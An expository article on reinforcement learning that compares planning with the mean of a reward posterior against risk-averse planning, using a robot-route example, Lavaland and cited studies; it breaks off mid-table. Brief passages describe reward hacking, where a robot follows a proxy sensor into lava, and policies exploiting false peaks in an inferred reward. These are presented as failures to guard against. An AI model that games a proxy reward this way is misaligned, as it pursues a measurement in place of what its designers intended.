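# Planning with the mean of a reward posterior versus risk-averse planning under reward uncertainty

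## Planning when the reward function is uncertain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts over time to maximize its total reward. The reward is a number that a reward function assigns to each state or action. Textbook problems provide this function, but in practice someone has to write it, and they often get it wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who builds a robot for lawns and dirt paths and never thinks of lava, so the robot's reward function gives lava an arbitrary score. The function can also be learned from people, but their demonstrations and stated preferences are ambiguous and noisy, as Brown (2025) stresses in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, and more than one reward function will usually fit them.

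An agent can represent that doubt as a set of candidate reward functions, each with a probability, instead of settling on one arbitrarily. Mean planning chooses the plan with the highest return averaged over the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. Risk-averse planning gives extra weight to the reward functions under which a plan does badly, and accepts a somewhat lower average return to guard against them. Worst-case planning, the extreme form of risk aversion, judges a plan by its lowest return under any candidate.

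### States, policies and returns

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that shrinks a reward t steps away by γᵗ. A policy assigns to every state a probability for each action; a plan such as "drive straight to the goal" is a simple policy. The return of a policy π under a reward function r is its expected discounted total reward:

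ρ(π, r) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The expectation E covers everything that chance may do along the way.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, write the same quantity in a form that makes reward uncertainty much easier to handle. Let u(s, a) be the policy's occupancy, the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. Every time the agent takes a in s, at some step t, it adds γᵗ r(s, a) to the total. Collect all the visits to the same pair, take r(s, a) outside the expectation, and the return becomes

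ρ(π, r) = Σ u(s, a) r(s, a), summed over all pairs of state and action.

This is the inner product of the occupancies and the rewards. The occupancies depend on the policy and the transition probabilities, while the rewards do not depend on the policy. So an agent that knows its environment but is uncertain about its reward function can predict what a plan will do on average, but not how much reward it will earn. Policies and occupancies correspond one to one (dividing u(s, a) by the total for state s recovers the action probabilities), so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a feasible list of occupancies.

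A robot is travelling to a goal with a reward of 12, and each stretch of ordinary ground has a reward of −1. The robot can go straight over two stretches of unfamiliar terrain (Short), go around over seven stretches of ordinary ground (Long), or stay where it is and earn nothing (Stay). The trip is brief enough to ignore discounting. The occupancies of unfamiliar terrain, ordinary ground and the goal, in that order, are (2, 0, 1) for Short, (0, 7, 1) for Long and (0, 0, 0) for Stay. If the unfamiliar terrain is as harmless as ordinary ground, the rewards are (−1, −1, 12), so Short returns 2 × (−1) + 12 = 10 and Long returns 7 × (−1) + 12 = 5. If the terrain is mildly bad, at −3 per stretch, Short returns 6. At −16 per stretch, Short returns −20. Long returns 5 in every case because it never crosses unfamiliar terrain.

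### Where the probabilities come from

The reward posterior is the probability distribution over candidate reward functions given the agent's evidence, which can be of different kinds. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a candidate is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if that candidate were correct.

The oldest kind of evidence about reward in this literature is demonstration. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) assumes an expert who tries to maximise reward but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability that the expert takes action a in state s is proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking a and acting optimally afterwards under the candidate reward function, and β expresses how reliable the expert is. The product of these probabilities over all observed actions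 is the probability of the demonstration. A four-state example in the paper shows why a single best-fitting reward function is not enough, because a high reward at any one of three states would explain the same behaviour. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) points out that several reward functions can explain an expert's behaviour equally well even in the limit of many demonstrations.

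A second kind of evidence is a comparison, in which a person looks at two trajectories (records of what an agent did) and picks the better one. The model in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) sets the probability that the person picks the first at 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first trajectory's total reward minus the second's under the candidate reward function. If the difference is 0, the person is equally likely to pick either trajectory, and if it is 2, they pick the better one about 88% of the time. To combine many comparisons, the agent multiplies the probabilities of all the answers together and then by the prior, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) uses comparisons to score a candidate without first working out optimal behaviour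 under it. The evidence can also be a reward function that a designer wrote down, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat as evidence of the one she meant, informative only about the environments she had in mind. Where there is no evidence yet, the agent can use a prior learned from earlier tasks.

Suppose the robot's posterior gives probability 0.6 to a reward function under which the terrain is harmless, 0.3 to one under which it is mildly bad and 0.1 to one under which it is ruinous. If all the robot's evidence came from ordinary ground, these probabilities are the same as its prior. The three reward functions agree about ordinary ground, so each demonstration or answer is as likely under any one of them as under the others, and Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged. This is a problem for both planning with the mean and risk-averse planning, because the robot may have no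 evidence about the terrain whose reward matters most.

| Plan | R1: harmless (0.6) | R2: mildly bad (0.3) | R3: ruinous (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 6 | −20 |
| Long | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A realistic table would have many more columns but would otherwise be the same. Researchers usually cannot write the posterior as a formula, so they draw a sample of reward functions from it and weight them equally. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 for each of two small case studies.

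### Doubt about the reward and chance in the outcome

Each cell of the table already averages over chance events, such as the robot's wheels slipping or a gust pushing it off its line. The entry for Short under R2 would be 6 whether the return was certain to be 6 or had an even chance of being 12 or 0.

Researchers use two pairs of names for this distinction. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the variability of events and which more data cannot reduce. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls these parametric and internal uncertainty, and explains them with two experiments. The first illustrates internal uncertainty by running a fixed policy many times in a single decision process, where the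 totals vary because the transitions and rewards are random. The second illustrates parametric uncertainty by drawing many decision processes from the posterior, running the same policy repeatedly in each, and comparing the average totals across processes. If only the reward function varies between processes in the second experiment, the averages are a row of the table.

Random variation in reward averages out over repeated decisions, but uncertainty about the reward function does not. Suppose a robot crosses the terrain 1,000 times, and each crossing independently yields 10 with probability 0.6, 6 with probability 0.3 and −20 with probability 0.1. The robot can expect a total close to 5,800, because good and bad crossings offset one another. Now suppose the uncertainty is about which reward function is right, and the robot learns nothing about this as it crosses. The same reward function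 applies to every crossing, so the total is 10,000, 6,000 or −20,000, with the same three probabilities. The average of those totals is still 5,800, but there is a 10% chance of a loss 1,000 times as large as the loss from a single crossing.

Mean planning and risk-averse planning differ in how they treat the risk of having the wrong reward function. Both average over chance inside each cell. As *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* notes, an objective built from expected values in this way is neutral towards aleatoric uncertainty, and it suits problems where the policy will run many times. A robot that makes only one trip might have reason to account for chance as well, but that calls for separate treatment. Randomness in the reward itself also counts as chance. Bajgar and colleagues observe that the expert in their model responds only to the expected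 reward, so demonstrations carry information only about that expectation.

*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2025) illustrates the problem with merging the risk within each possible distribution and the uncertainty about which distribution is true. In its example, a policymaker cares about the average income of the poorest 5% but doesn't know the true distribution of incomes. The policymaker could blend all the possible distributions into one and look at its bottom 5%, or calculate the average income of the poorest 5% under each distribution and then look at those averages across the worse half of the distributions. Han and colleagues prefer the second method because it protects the poor against the policymaker's ignorance of the true distribution, whereas the first describes the poor as the policymaker subjectively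 pictures them. Their formal work concerns uncertain transitions, but the same layering applies directly to uncertain rewards. In their terms, the inner measure is the plain expectation in each cell of the robot's table, and the open question is which outer measure to apply along the row.

### Reducing a row to one number

To choose a plan, the agent has to rank the plans, each of which has three numbers in the table. Sometimes it can do this without combining the three numbers into one. Long scores higher than Stay in every column, so any sensible rule will rank Long above Stay. Short and Long are harder to compare, because Short scores higher under R1 and R2 but lower under R3.

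Mean planning multiplies each entry by its probability and adds:

- Short: 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × (−20) = 5.8
- Long: 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5
- Stay: 0

Planning with the mean picks Short. Worst-case planning uses only the lowest entry in each row, which is −20 for Short, 5 for Long and 0 for Stay, so it picks Long. The two rules disagree even though they start from the same candidates, probabilities and returns.

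Mean planning and worst-case planning also use the probabilities differently. If R1 stays twice as likely as R2, mean planning switches to Long once the probability of R3 passes about 0.13, so an error of a few hundredths in the robot's estimate of 0.1 could change its choice. Worst-case planning depends on which reward functions are on the list, not on how probable they are. As long as R3 is on the list, it picks Long whether R3 has probability 0.1 or one in a million.

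There is a continuous range of options between planning for the mean and planning for the worst case. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes a scheme due to Chen and Bowling that ranks a plan's returns across the posterior from worst to best and assigns a weight to each percentile. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the lowest return gives the worst case. Spreading the weight evenly over a band of the lowest percentiles gives the average of the bad cases, one of several intermediate measures that risk-averse planners use. In this scheme, mean planning is one choice of weights among many, and it needs justification as much as the others do.

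Brown and colleagues use two examples to argue that the user should be able to set the degree of caution to suit the application. A self-driving car that detects an unknown object on the road should treat it as a hazard and slow down or change lanes. A vacuuming robot that meets an unknown pattern on the floor risks much less and can reasonably carry on. A defender of planning with the mean can accept both judgments and still resist the conclusion, because the car's worst payoff is far more negative than the robot's and averaging already accounts for that difference. If −20 and 0.1 fully capture how bad and how likely the ruinous case is, it is not obvious why that case should get extra weight. A defender of caution has to explain what those two numbers leave out or why an agent should not trust them.

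## The case for planning with the mean

An agent that wants the plan with the highest average return does not have to score every plan under every candidate reward function. It can average the candidates into a single reward function and plan as if that one were certain. The shortcut is exact, and the proof takes three lines. Let R be a reward function drawn from the posterior, and let r̄(s, a) be the posterior average of the reward for taking action a in state s. For any policy π with occupancies u(s, a),

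E[ρ(π, R)] = E[ Σ u(s, a) R(s, a) ]

= Σ u(s, a) E[R(s, a)]

= ρ(π, r̄)

The first line writes the return as occupancies times rewards. The second moves the average inside the sum, which is valid because the occupancies don't depend on which reward function is right. The result is the return of π under r̄. The equality holds for every policy, so a policy that maximizes one side also maximizes the other.

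For the robot, the average reward for a stretch of unfamiliar terrain is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−16) = −3.1. The candidates assign the same rewards to ordinary ground and the goal, so those stay at −1 and 12. Short returns 2 × (−3.1) + 12 = 5.8 and Long returns 5, as before. Averaging the rewards first saves no work with three plans and three candidates, but it leaves the agent with only one planning problem to solve even when there are 2,000 sampled reward functions and too many policies to list.

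### Ramachandran and Amir's theorem

Ramachandran and Amir proved a version of this result in 2007, in terms of loss instead of return. For a given reward function, the regret at each starting state is the gap between the best achievable value and the value that the policy achieves. They combine the regrets from all states into a single loss with a p-norm. For p = 1, the loss is the sum of the regrets, and for p = 2, it is the square root of the sum of their squares. They showed that the optimal policy for the mean reward function minimizes the average loss over the distribution of reward functions, for every p.

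The proof begins with the same linearity. A policy's value from any state is a weighted sum of the rewards, and the weights don't depend on the reward function, so the optimal policy for the mean reward has the highest average value from every state. It also has the lowest average regret from every state, because the best achievable value under each reward function doesn't depend on the agent's policy. Summing over states then proves the theorem for p = 1.

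The last step fails for larger p. A counterexample has two starting states and two equally likely reward functions. Policy A has regrets of 1 and 0 from the two states under the first reward function, and 0 and 1 under the second. Policy B has no regret under the first reward function and regrets of 1.1 and 1 under the second. Average regret from the two states is 0.5 and 0.5 for A, and 0.55 and 0.5 for B, and one can easily build a decision process in which A is the best policy for the mean reward. With p = 1, the average loss is 1 for A and 1.05 for B, consistent with the theorem. With p = 2, it is 1 for A and about 0.74 for B, so B has the lower loss.

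This gap in the theorem weakens the case for planning with the mean only slightly. An agent with a known distribution over starting states cares about a weighted sum of regrets, which behaves like the p = 1 case. The exception also doesn't support risk-averse planning, since the 2-norm favours B because all of B's losses fall under one reward function.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the sound version of the claim, which is that for given dynamics, the optimal policy for the posterior mean minimizes average regret. In the robot's case, the best plan for each reward returns 10 under R1, 6 under R2 and 5 under R3, an average of 8.3. Subtracting each plan's average return from 8.3 gives average regrets of 2.5 for Short, 3.3 for Long and 8.3 for Stay, the same ranking as before. So if some policy is optimal under every candidate reward, planning with the mean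 will find such a policy, because only a policy that is optimal under every candidate has an average regret of zero.

### What the agent gains

Since r̄ is an ordinary reward function, any standard planner can optimize it. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, estimate r̄ without computing a posterior. They train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, and penalize the squared error of its predictions. The posterior mean minimizes expected squared error, so with enough data and a flexible enough network the output approaches r̄. They also extend Ramachandran and Amir's argument from finite decision processes to continuous ones, provided that returns are bounded, the state and action sets are compact, and the training examples come from the same distribution as the behaviour the agent will later see.

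In one of their tests, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations only gestured towards the goal. Standard reinforcement learning on the inferred reward closed about 82% of the initial distance to the goal on average, against 90% with the true reward. The imitation methods in the comparison made no progress. The failures came mostly from reward examples that did not cover the places a policy might explore. In those cases, the network sometimes produced a reward function with false peaks, which the policy exploited. The theorem applies to the exact posterior mean, but a planner can exploit errors in an estimate of it.

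Mean planning also never needs to randomize, because in a finite decision process some deterministic policy is always optimal for the mean. If the robot tosses a fair coin between Short and Long, its average return is 5.4, halfway between 5.8 and 5, and no mixture can beat the better of the two. A deterministic policy makes the agent's behaviour easier to predict and check. Mean planning also doesn't require anyone to decide how cautious the agent should be. It needs no reference plan either, since adding a constant to every plan's return under one candidate leaves the ranking by averages unchanged.

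The main argument for planning with the mean is that, if the posterior is right, no other rule can achieve a higher average return. Bajgar and colleagues measured this advantage in 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds, with five short demonstrations in each. They sampled the reward posterior with a slow but accurate method called ValueWalk, then computed one policy for the mean and a cautious policy for the average return over the worst 10% of the posterior. They scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy under the true reward scores 100. Averaged over the posterior, the mean policy scored 112.1 and the cautious policy 107.7 (scores can exceed 100 because some candidate reward functions offer more reward than the true one). Over the worst 10% of the posterior, the mean policy scored 59.9 and the cautious policy 62.1. Under the true reward functions, the mean policy scored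 75.4 and the cautious policy 75.8, with standard errors of 1.8 and 1.3. The advantage that the theorem guarantees was therefore too small to detect with 100 true reward functions.

The results depended on the quality of the posterior. With Bajgar and colleagues' own faster approximation, the mean policy did somewhat better than the cautious policy under the true reward (70.8 versus 66.9). With an older approximation, AVRIL, the mean policy scored −22.2, worse than acting at random, while the cautious policy scored 36.7. The guarantee for the mean holds only "if the posterior is right", and AVRIL's was badly overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time.

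### Where the averaging step fails

The second line of the proof treats the occupancies as fixed while the reward function varies. They are no longer fixed if the dynamics are uncertain and correlated with the reward. Suppose that ruinous terrain is also boggy, so that the robot must cross four stretches of it instead of two. Under R3, Short now returns 12 − 4 × 16 = −52, which lowers its average return to 2.6, well below Long's 5. A robot that separately averages the reward per stretch (−3.1) and the number of stretches (2.2) gets 12 − 2.2 × 3.1 = 5.18 and wrongly sticks with Short, because it ignores that the extra stretches come exactly when each stretch is at its worst.

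If the dynamics are uncertain but independent of the reward, the agent can still replace the reward function with its mean, but it can't do the same with the dynamics. Suppose another route to the goal has two locked gates and no other penalties, and the robot's key is equally likely to open both gates or neither. The route's average return is 0.5 × 12 = 6. In a model with averaged dynamics, each gate opens independently with probability 0.5, so the robot gets through both with probability 0.25 and the average return is 3. A robot that planned with this model would take Short, at its original average of 5.8, even though the gated route's true average is higher. This happens because the return is linear in the rewards but depends on products of transition probabilities across steps, and the average of a product is not in general the product of the averages.

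Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider two objectives in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*. If the agent draws a model of the dynamics at the start of an episode and keeps it throughout, the policy with the highest average return is the Bayes-optimal one. In the objective they mainly study, the agent draws a new model at every step, and the value equation is that of a single averaged model. The average return is still a sound objective under uncertain dynamics, but an ordinary planner can no longer be relied on to maximize it. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) points out that the value function then no longer measures the value of being in a state, because the agent does not know which model it is in. Policies that use the history can in principle do better than policies that use only the current state, since each observed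 transition is evidence about the model.

The proof also fails if the robot receives evidence about the reward during the trip. If it turns back on discovering that the first stretch is disastrous, its occupancies depend on which reward function is right. Planning ahead for such evidence requires a different calculation.

A subtler mistake is to average the parameters of the reward model instead of the reward values in each state. When the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as in Brown and colleagues' formulation, both methods give the same result. With a neural network or any other nonlinear model, the results can differ greatly. Suppose the robot's model has a hazard level h and sets the terrain's reward to −h². The three candidates then have h = 1, about 1.73 and 4. The average hazard level is about 1.52, which gives a reward of −2.3 per stretch and a return of 7.4 for Short instead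 of the correct 5.8. The robot picks Short either way. But if the probability of R3 were 0.2, with R1 still twice as likely as R2, Short's correct average would be 2.9 and Long would be the better plan. Averaging the parameter would instead give Short a return of about 5.6, and the robot would choose it.

### The mean and the most probable reward function

Many methods plan with the single most probable reward function, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, instead of the posterior mean. In the robot's posterior, the MAP estimate is R1, under which the terrain is harmless, so the robot again picks Short. But it now expects to earn 10 instead of 5.8, and it ignores the possibility of ruin.

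Mean planning stops choosing Short once the probability of R3 reaches 0.13, but a robot that plans for the most probable reward function keeps choosing it until R3 becomes more probable than R1, which happens at 0.4 if R1 stays twice as likely as R2. At 0.3, that robot still chooses Short, even though Short's average return is about 0.07, against 5 for Long. Ramachandran and Amir had a related worry that the highest peak of a distribution represents it poorly when there are several peaks, which they regarded as typical of inverse reinforcement learning (inferring rewards from demonstrations).

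Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the posterior mean averages over all reward functions, including infinitely many under which the expert's behaviour would be a mistake, and so can recommend behaviour quite unlike the expert's. Their example is a chain of five states. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the best policy is to keep heading right. The agent sees the expert make the correct choice in all five states and already knows the three middle rewards. The optimal policy for the posterior mean still stays at the left end under both priors tested, and with the uniform prior it also turns back from the second state. The most probable reward function yields the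 correct policy with either prior.

The objection therefore applies to the policy as well as the recovered reward. But it doesn't contradict the theorem, because staying at the left end does have the higher average return under this agent's posterior. The problem is the posterior itself. Choi and Kim centred their priors for the two ends on the true values, 0.1 and 1, with a variance of 1, but restricted rewards to the range from 0 to 1. Cutting off the bell curves this way moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54, so before seeing any data the agent expects the two ends to be almost equally good. The peaks stay at 0.1 and 1, which favours the most probable reward function. That can't be the whole explanation, because the uniform prior doesn't favour it in this way.

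Planning with the mean departs from the expert's policy only because the agent's model of the expert allows for mistakes. The reward functions that make the expert's policy optimal are exactly those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so any average of them also makes it optimal. If the posterior gave no probability to reward functions under which the expert is wrong, the expert's policy would therefore be optimal under the mean. A designer who is sure that the expert is reliable can build that into the agent's model of the expert and still plan with the mean.

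Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates in larger gridworlds, using the same prior and the same model of the expert for both. The table gives the error in the recovered reward weights and the policy's shortfall from the optimal return under the true reward, averaged over ten sets of training data. Lower is better in every column.

| States and reward weights | Prior | Weight error, mean | Weight error, MAP | Shortfall, mean | Shortfall, MAP |
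|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24, 36 weights | Uniform | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 24 × 24, 144 weights | Uniform | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 32 × 32, 64 weights | Uniform | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 32 × 32, 256 weights | Uniform | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| 24 × 24, 36 weights | True Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 24 × 24, 144 weights | True Gaussian | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
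| 32 × 32, 64 weights | True Gaussian | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 32 × 32, 256 weights | True Gaussian | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Choi and Kim's figures only partly support their description of the MAP estimate as consistently better on both measures. With the uniform prior, the mean recovered the weights more accurately than the MAP estimate in all four settings but led to a worse policy in three. With the true Gaussian prior, the mean did worse in every comparison, though mostly by a little.

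In a simulated car race, a small difference in estimated reward led to a large difference in behaviour. The expert cared mainly about reaching the goal (weight 1) and slightly about driving fast (weight 0.1). Both estimates put too much weight on speed, 0.32 for the mean and 0.29 for MAP. The expert took about 20 steps to reach the goal and the MAP policy about 25, while the mean policy took about 33 because it spent longer driving fast around the track. When the expert preferred to drive slowly, both methods recovered the right behaviour.

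These losses are real, but they are poor evidence against averaging itself. Choi and Kim scored each policy under the true reward function, not by its average over the posterior, on which no policy can beat the exact mean policy. With a correct prior and a correct model of the expert, the mean policy should also do best under the true reward on average over many draws. However, the gridworld demonstrations came from an optimal expert, while the agent's model allowed for errors. The mean was also estimated by sampling, which took much longer to converge than MAP, and no result is reported for it in the largest problems. The experiments are better read as a warning that the mean is sensitive to probability spread over implausible reward functions, and that this can hurt performance more than ignoring everything but the posterior's peak.

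### A compromise that no candidate endorses

The mean reward function works just as well for computing average returns if the robot is certain that the function is false. This answers another complaint, that the mean may be a reward function nobody believes in. The robot plans as if each stretch of terrain were worth −3.1, when it is certain that the true figure is −1, −3 or −16.

The complaint is stronger when applied to the plan, because mean planning can choose a plan that is not the best under any candidate reward function. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. Plan A returns 10 under the first and 0 under the second, plan B returns 0 and 10, and plan C returns 6 under both. Mean planning picks C, which is a sensible hedge because it averages 6 while A and B each average 5. Planning for the most probable reward function would never choose C. Mean planning can therefore hedge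 without any explicit aversion to risk if the hedge has the highest average return.

The best plan under the mean is also never one that does worse than some single alternative under every candidate reward, because a plan's return under the mean is the average of its returns under the candidates. Averaging the rewards' parameters instead can lead to such a plan. If a delivery belongs at either the left door or the right door, averaging the two locations sends the robot to the wall between them, while averaging the rewards puts half the reward at each door and none at the wall.

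The remaining complaint is that the mean discards the spread of the posterior. A robot certain that the terrain was worth −3.1 per stretch would make the same choices as this one, which faces a 10% chance of ruin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept the averaging result and treat it as a reason not to maximize expected reward, because doing so ignores the uncertainty they had worked to give the agent. A defender of the mean can reply that the uncertainty has already had an effect, since it lowered the reward the robot assigns to the terrain from −1, the most probable value, to −3.1. Giving the spread any further weight means accepting a lower average return, which standard expected utility theory allows only if the returns don't measure everything at stake.

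Brown and colleagues' machine-replacement problem illustrates that trade-off. A factory can replace a machine's parts at a fairly predictable cost or let the machine age. Letting it age costs less on average, but the cost has a long tail that grows as the machine gets older. The optimal policy for the mean therefore never replaces any parts.

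## The case for risk-averse planning

A factory manager who replaces the parts pays more on average to avoid rare, large losses. The robot can make the same kind of trade by going around, which lowers its average reward by 0.8.

Whether risk-averse planning is worth its drawbacks depends partly on what the mean leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not want to average over the uncertainty in the reward. Their method separates the parts of a reward function that the designer has in effect tested from the parts she has not. A robot that plans with the mean keeps only one number for each part and loses this distinction.

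### The designer's reward function as evidence

The inference assumes that a designer tries out her reward function in a training environment. She tends to write one that produces good behaviour there, judged by the reward function she really has in mind. To turn this into probabilities, describe each trajectory by its feature counts φ, such as the number of stretches of dirt and of grass that it crosses. The trajectory's reward is w · φ, where the weights w give the reward per stretch of each kind. Let φ̃ be the average feature counts that the robot would collect in the training environment if it followed the written weights w̃. The probability that a designer with true weights w writes w̃ is

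P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

The exponent contains the true value of the behaviour that the written weights produce, and β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward function she could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior.

Suppose the training map offers two routes to the target, four stretches of dirt or two stretches of grass. Each stretch of dirt has a reward of −1, and each stretch of grass has a reward of either −1 or −3. The designer writes −3 for grass, so the robot takes the dirt route, for a total of −4. The grass route would total −6 if the true reward for grass is −3, and −2 if it is −1. Let β = 1, and assume that the designer could have written only these two reward functions and that the robot always follows the better route under the one she writes. The probability that she writes −3 is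 then e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.88 if the true reward is −3, and e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻²) = 0.12 if it is −1. Starting from even odds, the posterior odds are about seven to one that the true reward is −3.

The candidates can also differ in their lava weights. Neither route on the training map crosses lava, so the lava weight multiplies a count of 0 in every exponent, including those in Z(w). The probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 stay the same whether lava is worth −16, 0 or +16, so the robot learns about grass from the designer's reward function but nothing about lava. The designer may have written a number for lava, or her software may have produced one by accident, but that number had no effect on anything she could have observed.

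The exact calculation is hard because Z(w) depends on the robot's behaviour under every reward function the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the full set of reward functions with a random sample. The other treats the written reward function as β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them. A larger β represents more trust in the designer.

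After the inference, the robot has a narrow distribution for the weight on grass and a wide one for the weight on lava. If the prior for lava is centred on 0, averaging treats lava as neutral even though the robot knows nothing about it. In the harder of their experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, so a robot that gives lava its average weight of 0 prefers lava to grass. A defender of mean planning can answer that the prior is at fault, since nobody should expect unfamiliar red ground to be harmless on average. But someone then has to supply a pessimistic prior for things the designer did not think of, whereas risk-averse planning responds to the width of the distribution wherever it is centred.

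### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld called Lavaland, where a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The designer wants it to reach the target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava, but her training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experiment compared two robots by the share of test runs in which each touched lava. One combined the inference with worst-case planning, and the other took the reward function it was given literally and maximized it.

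In the first condition, which models an unforeseen side effect, the robot has a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. The literal robot uses whatever weight the written reward function gives lava. The cautious robot samples weights from its posterior, finds that the samples differ on lava, and chooses a trajectory that does well under the least favourable of them.

The second condition models reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a measurement that no longer tracks what it was supposed to measure. The robot has two terrain sensors, which always agree in training. On the test maps, one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. The written reward function uses the first sensor, so the literal robot heads for the lava if it is closer than the target. A reward function based on the second sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training,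 so the inference assigns the two functions equal probability. The cautious robot therefore goes to a target that both sensors recognize.

Mean planning would offer some protection in the second condition too. With rewards of 1 for the target and −0.2 for grass, a cell on which the sensors disagree averages 0.4, which is less than a real target is worth. But 0.4 is more than the 0.1 for dirt, so a mean planner would cross lava on the way to the target. A worst-case planner values the same cell at −0.2 and gains nothing by entering it.

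The other two conditions remove the indicators. The robot receives 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that depends on the terrain, and nobody has told it that lava exists. In one condition, the designer collects 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains and fits a linear reward function to the raw numbers. Many different sets of 50 weights produce much the same behaviour on familiar terrain, and some of them happen to penalize lava, so the cautious robot avoids lava here too. In the other condition, the designer trains a classifier that labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attaches rewards to the labels.

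The cautious robot touched lava less often than the literal one when it had terrain indicators, and the results with raw observations were similar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the share of runs that touched lava as bars, without printing the figures. The axis goes up to 40% for the two conditions with indicators and 80% for the two without.

Every method did much worse with the classifier. A classifier with only three labels has to give lava one of them, and on a map with many lava cells it will probably label at least one as target. Inference is also harder because the robot plans on terrain labelled by the classifier. The inference has to find a linear reward function that explains this behaviour and estimate how uncertain that function is. The weaker result raises serious doubt about the method's prospects, because the lava example is about a perception system that forces new objects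 into old categories.

Two features of the experiment limit its support for risk aversion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the planner from six variants, which differed in whether they took the worst case per step or per trajectory and in the reference point for rewards. They chose the best one in a preliminary comparison on the same side-effect and reward-hacking features, so the main results for those conditions probably overstate the planner's advantage. More importantly, the literal robot neither infers a posterior nor plans cautiously, so the comparison cannot separate the benefits of inference and caution. Including a third robot that planned with the mean of the same posterior would have helped to separate them.

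*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reports a study in which thirty people recruited online designed rewards for five gridworld maps. The study then measured regret on 100 new maps. When participants wrote a single reward function for all five maps, planning with the mean of the inferred posterior gave lower regret than following the written function literally. Inference can therefore help without risk aversion. But participants used sliders to set the terrain weights themselves, so the study did not really test terrain that nobody foresaw, where the argument for risk-averse planning is strongest.

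### The pot of gold

The robot in Lavaland avoids lava because the posterior leaves lava's reward uncertain, not because the robot has learned that lava is bad. The posterior would be just as uncertain about an unforeseen pot of gold, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid the gold too.

The loss from worst-case planning can be arbitrarily large. Suppose there were only two candidate reward functions, and Short returned 4 under the first and 100 under the second. Worst-case planning would compare 4 with Long's certain 5 and choose Long, however unlikely the first candidate was. The Lavaland experiment can't measure such a loss. Its test maps contain lava but no gold, and it counts only contact with lava, so a robot that refused to enter any unfamiliar cell would get a perfect score.

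A defender of risk-averse planning can reply that unexpected hazards like lava are more common than unexpected rewards like gold. A designer who has thought about her robot's task will usually have mentioned the main sources of reward, and most ways an unplanned event can affect the task are harmful. This is plausible for a delivery robot but less so for an agent whose job is to look for new opportunities. It is also a claim about probabilities, so a planner that uses the posterior mean could include it in its prior.

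Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the posterior will be better used to ask the designer about whatever it leaves uncertain. An agent that has to act without asking can at least be less cautious than a worst-case planner. Brown and colleagues argue that planning only for unlikely disasters leads to absurd behaviour, even when the stakes are high. In their example, a self-driving car never merges onto a busy highway. They favour adjustable caution, which requires a measure of risk.

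### Measures of risk

Each risk measure turns a plan's returns across the posterior into a single score. Long scores 5 on every measure because it returns 5 under every candidate. Short's score depends on the measure and on a setting that someone has to choose. The last column gives the settings at which the robot switches to Long.

| Measure | Setting | Short's score | Long wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
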